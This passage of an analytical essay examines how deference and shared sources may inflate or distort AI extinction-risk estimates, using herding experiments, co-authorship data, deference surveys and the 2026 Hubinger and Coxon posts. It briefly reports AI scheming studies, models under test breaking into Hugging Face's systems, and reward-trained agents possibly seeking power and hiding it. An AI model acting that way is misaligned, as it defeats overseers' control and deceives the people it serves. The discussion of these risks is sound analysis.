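About 35% of third-round answers involved the necessary subtraction, which surprised the experimenters, but few participants managed the more complicated corrections needed in later rounds. In most games the final answers were about ten times too far from zero. According to Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's 2015 draft of the paper, people in the last three rounds earned £8.90 on average and would have earned £16.60 if they had reported only their own coin flips.

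The draft also describes a game in which the correct total before the last round was −12. Three of the four final answers were below −1,600. The most extreme, −2,046, came from a participant who had made all the right subtractions. Those subtractions work only if everyone earlier has made them too, and they hadn't. A reader who corrects p(doom) estimates for shared sources runs the same risk, because the right size for the correction depends on how well the people quoted had corrected their own estimates.

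In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, by contrast, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues had people take turns estimating what a good was worth, after seeing earlier estimates and a private clue. The results matched a model in which people are overconfident about their own information, but not one in which they double count other people's. This fits reasonably well with the mild damage that Eyster and colleagues found when people answered one at a time. Double counting seems to do the most harm when people hear from several others who have all drawn on the same earlier speakers. Discussion of AI risk looks more like that than like answering one at a time, since dozens of people publish their views after reading the same few authors. The same is true of teams of forecasters who all read one another's comments.

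One person can both underweight other people's judgments and double count them. Suppose Ben starts at 1% and hears an argument that should multiply his odds by 5, raising his estimate to about 5%. He gives it only half the proper weight, so he multiplies his odds by the square root of 5, or about 2.2, and says 2%. He then hears the same argument from three more people and gives each of them half weight too. In total he has multiplied his original odds by 25, so he now says 20%, which is four times too high even though he underweighted every person he listened to.

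A large crowd can sway even people who have good reason to trust their own judgment. Eyster and colleagues cite experiments by March and Ziegelmeyer in which participants with very precise private information tended to lose money when a large enough crowd of less informed people contradicted them. In the AI debate, a technical specialist could likewise defer to a worried community or to a sceptical profession.

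### When exchanging estimates makes a group more accurate

Researchers also disagree about whether talking helps a group. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions five times each. Between answers, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all the estimates, and a control group saw nothing. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. Participants also grew more confident.

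The narrowing can hide how wrong a group might be. If estimates run from 20 to 120 and the true value is 100, the range includes it, but after discussion the estimates might run from 50 to 80, which excludes it. A policymaker who treats the range of p(doom) estimates in a close-knit group as the range of reasonable opinion could likewise underestimate how wrong the group might be, whether its members are concerned experts or superforecasters.

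The result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) notes that Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that people became more accurate after feedback from others, whether they received statistics or arguments. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Someone who moves from a wild guess towards the group's average usually becomes more accurate, but if everyone moves the same fraction of the way, the average doesn't change.

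Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed people in online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a dish. Participants answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing the estimates of the people they were connected to. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's estimates. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. In centralised networks, where everyone saw the estimate of one central person, the group moved towards that person's estimate and its average tended to become less accurate.

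Becker and colleagues explain how the decentralised result could arise without anyone bringing in new information. People whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs.

For example, suppose a dish has 600 calories and five people guess 550, 400, 350, 300 and 300, which average 380. If everyone moves halfway to the average, it stays at 380. But if the person who guessed 550 moves only a tenth of the way each round while the others move halfway, the average rises to 394 after one round and eventually to about 456. If the five instead listened to a single hub, the group would end up further from the truth if the hub had guessed 300, and much closer if the hub had guessed 550.

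Wide discussion of AI risk could therefore make a community's estimates more accurate even as they become less independent, provided that the better-informed people are the more stubborn ones. People who cook or diet have some idea that they know more than others about calories, but someone estimating extinction risk may refuse to move because of temperament or because she has publicly defended a figure for ten years. Both groups in the XPT were stubborn, so stubbornness doesn't show which of them was right.

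*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how social influence affects a crowd that starts out biased. People move towards the more common answers, so their estimates cluster more tightly around a value that may be far from the truth, and their agreement appears well-founded. To correct for this, the paper proposes taking into account how strongly individuals resist influence, which would be hard to apply to p(doom) for the reasons just given.

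Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) consider this incomplete. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of centralisation depends on how people's first estimates are distributed.

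This could matter for p(doom) because estimates of it are often very uneven. Suppose nine people say 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 30% and 60%. Their average is about 12%, well above what most of them think. If the best-supported figure were 2%, seven of the nine would be closer to it than the average, so the group would usually do better by following a randomly chosen member. If it were 20%, the average would be closer than any member. A hub can therefore improve a group's estimate or make it much worse, and nobody can tell which has happened without already knowing roughly the right answer.

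In ordinary tasks, herding doesn't seem to ruin most group estimates. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, and found that social influence sometimes caused herding and made the crowd's answers worse. This result is too weak to support a general rule that people should never see each other's estimates.

### Whether people notice that speakers influenced each other

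*Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, by Richardson, Davis and Keil, reviews several urn experiments in which people mostly didn't discount agreement that came from shared sources. Shared sources would matter less if they did. In a 2022 study by Xie and Hayes, participants heard several informants name the same colour. Some informants had spoken publicly in turn, so later ones could have followed earlier ones, and others had each reported privately. Participants trusted both kinds of agreement equally. When asked to compare the two side by side, 35% to 40% chose each as more informative and about a quarter saw no difference. In an earlier experiment by Whalen and colleagues, people did become more sceptical when all the informants had looked at one ball together instead of each drawing their own.

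Richardson and colleagues suspected that people would be warier if they had a social reason for doubt. They described a team of five choosing between a yellow and a blue model aeroplane. In their first experiment, with 238 participants, one team member privately preferred yellow and voted first, while the other four privately preferred blue. When the first voter was described as very popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one teammate to switch publicly to yellow, compared with 46 of 120 who were told nothing about his status. Most participants thought the teammates would still privately prefer blue, and sided with blue themselves.

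In the second experiment, 246 people saw only the public votes, which were all for yellow. They rated which design was better on a scale from 1 (definitely blue) to 20 (definitely yellow). The average rating was about 14.2 when the first speaker was anonymous and 12.9 when he was popular. People still trusted the unanimous vote, but somewhat less when they could imagine teammates voting yellow to please the first speaker. In a third experiment, with 241 people, the dissenter spoke last, and his popularity made no difference to which design participants thought was best.

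These participants were good at spotting insincerity. Critics mostly accuse the concerned experts of sincere deference, which is harder to spot. A researcher who has honestly raised her estimate out of respect for a colleague isn't hiding anything, so listeners have little reason to be suspicious. The discount should work better when experts keep their low estimates to themselves, or when a superforecaster fears looking naive in front of teammates.

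Richardson and colleagues also warn against being too suspicious of consensus. People outside the laboratory always learn from each other, and this can make a consensus more reliable, for instance when the first speakers know more than the rest.

### How far the results carry over

The questions in the calorie experiments have known answers, so researchers can tell whether a group's estimates improved. If a group's median p(doom) moves from 3% to 10% after discussion, researchers have no known answer that would show whether the group learned something or followed a hub. Narrower estimates and higher confidence don't show which happened, because learning and following a hub can both produce them.

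People who guess about urns or calories can often find out soon afterwards how they did, and over many rounds learn whose judgment to trust. People who work on extinction risk lack that feedback and choose whom to follow mostly by reputation. That probably makes following a hub more dangerous than in the laboratory, although laboratory participants don't always get feedback in time to use it either. Eyster and colleagues told theirs the correct totals only after the last decision.

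The participants were also strangers who had only small sums of money at stake and would never need each other's approval. Concerned experts and superforecasters often need their colleagues' approval, which should make them conform more in public than people did in the urn experiments, where the main mistake was following others too little.

However, participants in many of these studies saw only each other's numbers or choices. People who argue about AI often also publish their reasons, which a reader can check. Eyster and colleagues are unsure which way their results would shift outside the laboratory. People might handle repeated evidence better when they deal with real opinions instead of sums, or they might do worse because the experiment made the repetition unusually easy to see.

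## Ties and habits of deference among people concerned about AI risk

People who worry about AI risk often share a funder, an employer or a group of friends, unlike the strangers in the laboratory experiments. They have had plenty of chances to influence each other's estimates, and some openly say they defer. It is harder to find out how much this has changed their estimates.

### Shared forums, funders and careers

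*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, describes people concerned about AI risk as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Their article opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and picks her career accordingly. She ends up building language models at a tech company and reading safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. If asked for her p(doom), she could say that she had heard the case for concern from friends, books and researchers, but most of what she heard and read may go back to a handful of essays.

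The student is hypothetical, and we can't infer from a description of a community's institutions what its members' estimates would have been without them. Taking part also doesn't always mean agreeing. Ahmed said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that she has met people in EA-branded clothing who like the community but don't accept all its ideas. She also mentioned computer science professors who took money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fund and thought of it as just another grant.

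Ahmed's article appeared in a special issue whose editors had gathered critical papers that were proving hard to get published. The editors told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Much of what the article describes is easy to check, but its judgment that the community is insular warrants some of the caution that readers would apply to the community's own judgments.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes ties of money and friendship in more detail. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in EA, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Many researchers in the San Francisco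 Bay Area have close friends or partners in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so its funding evidently doesn't prevent all criticism.

Such ties could produce agreement through selection as easily as through deference. A donor who takes extinction seriously will mostly fund people who also take it seriously. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, people need the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Practices like these can filter people by opinion even if nobody intends it.

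Outsiders also contributed to the community's isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. For years, anyone who wanted to discuss extinction risk in detail had few people to talk to outside the community.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled researchers by the keywords in their papers and drew a network of the 4,564 who had written at least two, linking co-authors.

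Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. If one author was picked from each field, the two were within five co-authorship links of each other in only 16.9% of cases, compared with an expected 21.5% if the field labels had been random.

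The separation is real, but it looks moderate from these figures. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would be true with or without a split between the fields. About half the authors in the network also had keywords from both fields in their papers.

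Ethics researchers could be useful critics of p(doom) estimates because they know the technology, and some of them argue that the focus on extinction draws money and attention away from harms that are already happening. If safety researchers rarely work with them, bad arguments for a high estimate may go uncorrected for longer, and so may bad arguments on the ethics side for ignoring the risk.

However, the safety authors in this network are a different group from the concerned experts. Someone who publishes on making image classifiers more robust can count as a safety author and still think extinction from AI is absurd, and many people with high estimates write mainly on forums. According to Transformer, Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences, and one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk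 to. The most closely connected people may therefore be largely missing from the data.

The 83% also doesn't measure how closely safety researchers are tied to each other. It would be just as high if the field were a thousand separate pairs of co-authors as it would be if everybody had written with the same famous researcher. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, but most p(doom) arguments probably spread through what people read, which co-authorship leaves out.

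Overlapping authorship can also make experimental evidence less independent. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the studies reporting such behaviour, which creates a risk of groupthink. A reader who counts ten studies as ten separate findings may be counting one team's choices about test design and interpretation several times.

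### Early contact without agreement

Some people met the field's founders years before becoming influential in AI. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed the institute's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

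MIRI (2014) published a transcript and a list of twelve disagreements, with Yudkowsky on one side of all twelve. For example, he worried that an AI meant to make people happy might instead maximise the number of smiling faces and fill the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that class of failure implausible. They also thought it would not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions, whereas Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first. Karnofsky thought that better AI tools would later help with many of the hardest safety problems, but Yudkowsky feared there might be no time left by then.

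Knowing Yudkowsky clearly didn't make people agree with him, at least in 2013. But the three visitors never appear on opposite sides of the list. According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying he had often talked with the other two about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Counting them as three independent critics would have been overcounting, just as one might overcount believers. The list may exaggerate how much they agreed, though, because they had come to discuss MIRI, not each other.

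Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, both from MIRI, on the other hand, agreed on a plan for somewhat different reasons. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated on fewer possible developments than his own, perhaps because Yudkowsky had thought about them for longer. Muehlhauser supported technical research partly because he expected them to learn about strategy from it and to attract talented people. Their agreement is more informative than it would be if Muehlhauser had simply adopted Yudkowsky's reasons, although he may have given those reasons some weight.

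People in the field still disagree about it. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* draws on 17 interviews. To one reader, the experts' complaints about the field seemed to come from two camps, one that wanted it to be less insular and less extreme and another that wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies.

### Whom people say they defer to

Clarke guessed that all knowledge about timelines might come from about ten people, and he was mainly worried that this would cause overconfidence. People who keep hearing the same view, he wrote, could come to believe the community has the question "pretty worked out" when it doesn't. He also expected that people who talk to each other a lot would end up with similar timelines for no good reason.

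A commenter on his post described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter followed up with a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, so the reports apparently all came from one source. Hassabis was right, however, and AI reached that level about a year later.

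Another commenter admitted to deferring on AI risk itself. After reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, this person thought the argument that AI is dangerous made sense, and could probably have explained it, but was "mostly deferring to Eliezer", who had seemed much smarter on these subjects.

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the results of Clarke's October 2022 survey, in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the three sources they deferred to most on timelines. Respondents could name themselves. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. The results were similar when Clarke and his collaborator gave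 more points to a respondent's first choice than to the second or third.

Even these five people aren't five independent sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because he thought their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, which leaves three groups, with Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo in the other two. A commenter suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, in which case the sources would be even less independent than they appear from the answers.

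Many respondents named themselves, which is evidence against Clarke's worry if their answers are accurate. But they may have wanted to seem independent, even to themselves. One reader suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also warned that respondents had chosen to take part and probably weren't typical even of forum users, and that people differ on what counts as deferring rather than judging for themselves.

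The survey also asked about timelines, which are only one part of a p(doom) estimate. Two people could both take from Cotra an 80% chance that very advanced AI arrives this century. If one thinks such an AI would have a 5% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 40%, their extinction estimates for the century are 4% and 32%. The first is close to the estimate of the XPT's AI experts, and the second is far above it.

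People can also be influenced by those they distrust. A commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference", and gave Steven Pinker and the AI critic Gary Marcus as examples of people whose views the community tends to reject. If Marcus says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, someone who thinks he is usually wrong may raise their estimate. When a whole community distrusts the same critic, its members' errors become correlated, much as they do when everyone trusts the same person.

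### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is the most detailed argument about deferring to one person. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay, known as "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel put the risk this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

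Garfinkel based this on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless something prevented this. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he imagined a few programmers with little computing power producing an AI that would suddenly transform the world. Progress since then has instead taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked these examples, and he later conceded he hadn't done enough to defend his conclusion about how much people should defer.

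Garfinkel's evidence that people do defer is more useful here. He points out that "Death with Dignity" caused a big reaction although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he can't imagine the same essay having nearly as much effect under another author's name. The case is close to an ideal test of deference, but Garfinkel doesn't have anyone's estimates from before and after the essay. People who disagree with an alarming statement may also react strongly to it, as Garfinkel did.

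Members of the community don't simply copy Yudkowsky's estimate, which is close to 100%. One person debating Garfinkel's post put the risk below 50%. They have also dropped some of his arguments. Garfinkel says that many people in the field are no longer convinced by the case for a very sudden takeoff, which was once central to the argument for AI risk. Fewer people now use arguments that infer a future AI's behaviour from a theorem about rational choice, and at least one prominent researcher changed their mind after reading criticism of those arguments.

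A sceptic could reply that if people gave up an argument central to their view and stayed just as worried, the argument may not have been what convinced them. But they may instead have found better arguments, and Garfinkel allows that there could be strong ones that don't need a sudden takeoff. It would help to know whether they lowered their estimates when they gave up the old argument.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to Garfinkel's post in the comments. He thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that others look better largely because they have made few bold claims. In his view people should defer to Yudkowsky mainly on which ideas to take seriously, and should correct his probabilities for overconfidence. He gave a numerical example about whether the main claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely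 and everyone else in the field thinks it 10% likely. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it about 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

For Ngo, who was thinking about funding decisions, a doubling is a fairly small change. The same rule would have a much larger effect on someone whose own impression was 1%, moving them to about 14%, well above the XPT experts' median of 3%. Modest deference to one very worried person could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between experts and superforecasters. This example doesn't show that deference caused the actual gap, since people need not follow Ngo's rule and could equally defer to someone with a low estimate.

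Ngo also argued that the EA community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence of his judgment than anything in Garfinkel's post. Garfinkel wasn't convinced. The shift counts in Yudkowsky's favour if EA members moved because they had examined the arguments, but if they moved because they trusted him, counting it means counting his own opinion twice. So we need to know how much they deferred to him before we can treat their agreement as a reason to trust his judgment.

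A person's history can help show how independent their view is. Karnofsky was once publicly rather dismissive of AI risk, then came to take it seriously and wrote an account of why. Garfinkel counts this in favour of Karnofsky's judgment. Anyone can check the reasons in that account, but Karnofsky had talked with people in the field for years, and even he may not know how much those conversations changed his view.

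### When it makes sense to defer

Many people in these communities think that deference is often right. The essay *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes deferring to people because they know more from deferring because a role or social expectation calls for it. The first lets people use others' knowledge without repeating their work, and the second helps a group act together. The two are easy to confuse. For example, someone who joins an organisation that plans for advanced AI within five years has to work to that plan, and after a while she may start to believe that advanced AI will arrive by then.

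People also defer because they can't investigate everything. *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) attributes effective altruism's habit of deference partly to organisations like GiveWell, which exist because judging charities well takes a full-time team. A donor who follows such a team's advice will usually do more good than one who spends an evening on the question. Joey has also found that highly involved members often defer on which cause to work on and which career to choose. Someone whose job is testing AI models for dangerous abilities may have no time to study AI timelines as well, and would be foolish to ignore people who have studied them. This division of labour can improve each person's estimate, but it makes a survey of their estimates less informative.

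The physician Gregory Lewis went further in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that on most questions people should give almost no weight to the view they personally find most persuasive and follow an idealised consensus of experts instead. Part of his case is that two equally capable people who have studied the same evidence are in the same position. If one says 5% and the other says 30%, neither has a good reason to favour a figure just because it is their own.

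*Epistemic deference* points out that a modest person tries to average the views of those around them, while a deferential one can pick a single person and ignore everybody else. Lewis's argument for modesty therefore gives little support to a newcomer who adopts Yudkowsky's near-certainty while most other experts disagree with him. Lewis also thought that members of EA and the rationalist community were too quick to trust their own judgment over that of outside experts. *Epistemics Part 1* similarly suggests that readers in EA might do better to defer more to traditional scholarship and less to young authors without much training in the subject.

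For AI risk, it isn't obvious which experts to defer to. Someone who averages the opinions of researchers who work on extinction risk will probably get a much higher number than someone who averages superforecasters, and both can claim to be epistemically modest. If all the experts deferred as Lewis recommends and reported only their adjusted beliefs, they would mostly be repeating each other. Lewis himself keeps his independent impressions separate from his all-things-considered beliefs, as Michael Aird (MichaelA) also recommends.

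Many of these sources come from inside the community, which counts somewhat in its favour. Its members described the problem, asked each other to say whom they were deferring to, and ran a survey about it. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has often warned against excessive deference and has published his reasoning at length so that people can judge it. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment gives some reason to think that drawing attention to shared sources helps.

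Some people do follow the norm. In *Broad Timelines*, one writer gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and adds that deferring to other experts doesn't shift this estimate much towards longer timelines. But the commenter who told the Hassabis story said that people usually didn't answer when asked online whom they were deferring to. Garfinkel was most worried about newcomers, who are especially likely to defer to well-known figures and may not realise how widely opinions in the field vary. Many people in the field will be newcomers because it has been growing so fast.

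### How far deference moves the numbers

Even if people reported honestly how much they defer, their reports wouldn't show how deference affected the group's estimates. Suppose four people have independent impressions of 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, which average about 19%. Each truthfully says they give half the weight in their final estimate to the figure of the same researcher, whom they admire. If that figure is 20%, the four will report 11%, 12.5%, 20% and 35%. Their average hardly changes, but the range halves. If the figure is 90%, they will report between 46% and 70%, averaging about 55%.

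In both cases the four would give identical answers to a survey like Clarke's. To work out how deference had changed their estimates, one would also need to know their independent impressions and the figure they were moving towards. Data on social contact don't show its effect either. Far more of the XPT's experts than of its superforecasters had been to an EA meetup, but someone who went to one may have come away more worried, less worried or no different.

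The EA Forum user aaron_mai suggested a more direct test in the comments on Clarke's post. An experimenter would ask people in EA how likely some claim is, perhaps one about AI development, then show them another person's estimate and ask again. The other person could be a specialist, an academic from a different field or a layperson, either in EA or outside it. If participants moved further towards an EA member's estimate than towards the same estimate from an equally qualified outsider, the difference would measure how much they trust their own community beyond what its members' qualifications justify.

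## How particular extinction figures spread

Even without an experiment like aaron_mai's, researchers can trace individual numbers from the people who first gave them to the people who repeated them. Those who repeat a number can leave out its deadline, its definition of disaster or its author's doubts. They can also seem to support the number even if they never made an estimate of their own.

### One in ten and one in twenty

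In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten. He defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so it could include a world where people survive under machine control. He warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the AI estimate could range from about 3% to 30%. Quoting the estimate only as "Ord thinks 10%" leaves out both the range and the definition.

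Part of the figure came from other people. Ord started from the view of AI researchers, who gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. In an interview about the book, he put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at about one in five:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Most of those researchers had no connection to effective altruism, so Ord's use of their timelines doesn't suggest that he listened only to his own circle. But because his one-in-ten estimate draws on those timelines, a reader who treats the two as separate reasons to worry is counting the timelines twice.

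Joe Carlsmith also relied on earlier work. The four steps described earlier, which multiply to about 14%, end with AI systems doing enormous damage. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy had two more steps. He gave 40% to the damage growing until humanity had permanently lost power, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe:

0.14 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to the first step, that the necessary AI systems would become feasible by 2070. He explained that this was mainly his own forecast but drew on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. One of those investigations was Ajeya Cotra's timelines report, so Cotra probably influenced his extinction estimate. When forum users were later asked whom they deferred to on timelines, they named Cotra as often as themselves.

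In May 2022 Carlsmith added a one-sentence note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't give new values for the six steps, but fairly small changes would have been enough to produce the increase. For example, raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, as from 40% to 46%, doubles the result. Anyone who still cites his 5% is using a figure he abandoned after about a year. He also didn't explain in the note whether new evidence or other people's opinions had moved him.

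Reviewers of Carlsmith's report put their own probabilities into his six steps and got widely different results, from less than one in a million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 75% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Although they used the same steps, they clearly weren't copying his answer.

In 2020, Michael Aird began a public database of existential-risk estimates, including Ord's. He warned that people might anchor on the figures, meaning that they might stay close to a number they had just seen even if it carried little information. If a newcomer shifts her estimate towards the figures in the database and then adds it, the next reader sees one more number that seems to support the others. A database like this makes estimates easier to compare and trace to their sources, but also easier to copy.

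### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against harmful technology, used their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* to popularise the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because of our inability to control AI.

The claim came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group. It contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Only some respondents received the question behind the claim, and 162 answered it. Their median answer was 10%, so the "half of AI researchers" in the claim were roughly 81 people.

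A sample of 162 can be informative if it is representative. The larger problem is that 83% didn't reply, and nobody knows whether they were less worried than those who did. The slogan also changed the question, which had asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who expected people to survive under machine control could have answered 10% while thinking extinction very unlikely.

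The same survey also asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances in general, and the median answer was 5%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. But losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than from AI advances in general. The researchers' answers evidently depended on the wording or on who happened to get which question, and the figure in the slogan is the higher of the two.

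### The week of 8 September 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI company employees were already voicing alarm in public. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, as Nolan reports, and AI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully in the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

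The number that made the news came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied less than an hour and a half later, according to the timestamps on the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade", and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

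Other researchers backed Coxon without giving a figure, so his was the only estimate in these posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called his view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was frightened by the pace of progress but did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction.

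The next day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and published an estimate of a different event, a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these "all-things-considered" figures as his subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

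Christiano gave two main reasons. Companies might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress very suddenly. They also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing, and he thought recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical. He didn't mention Coxon in his statement, but he cited OpenAI's forecast that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months and a recent post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Christiano's estimate therefore depends partly on information from the company whose board he was joining, though he thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.

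Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that evening that a 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). He also thought it would be silly to say 1%, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. He had once expected any such disaster to be 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be ten years or less.

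Many people took Hinton's answer as independent support for Hubinger's figure, but Hinton had been giving similar numbers for years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him from April 2024, when he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but usually said 10% to 20% to take account of the opinions of people who thought it was smaller.

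Hinton's independent impression was therefore above 50%, and the lower figure was his all-things-considered belief. Deference lowered his public estimate, whereas critics of the concerned experts usually assume that it raises such estimates.

### How the figures changed in retelling

Within a week, reporters and commentators had changed the attribution and deadline of Hubinger's estimate. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a reporter summarised his post as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade. Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about the number. The summary made his personal estimate sound like the view of a group of scientists. The programme's host then attributed an estimate of roughly 10% to Coxon, as the Chinese report also did. Anyone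 who heard both versions could have concluded that two researchers had each arrived at the same estimate.

The deadline also changed as the figure spread. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, but paddo's summary changed it to "this decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his figure as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" may explain the change, since readers saw the two posts together and could easily attach Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's probability. The opening of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) similarly combined the posts, describing three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade".

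Shortening the deadline makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger may well expect the risk to vary from year to year, but he doesn't say so in his post.

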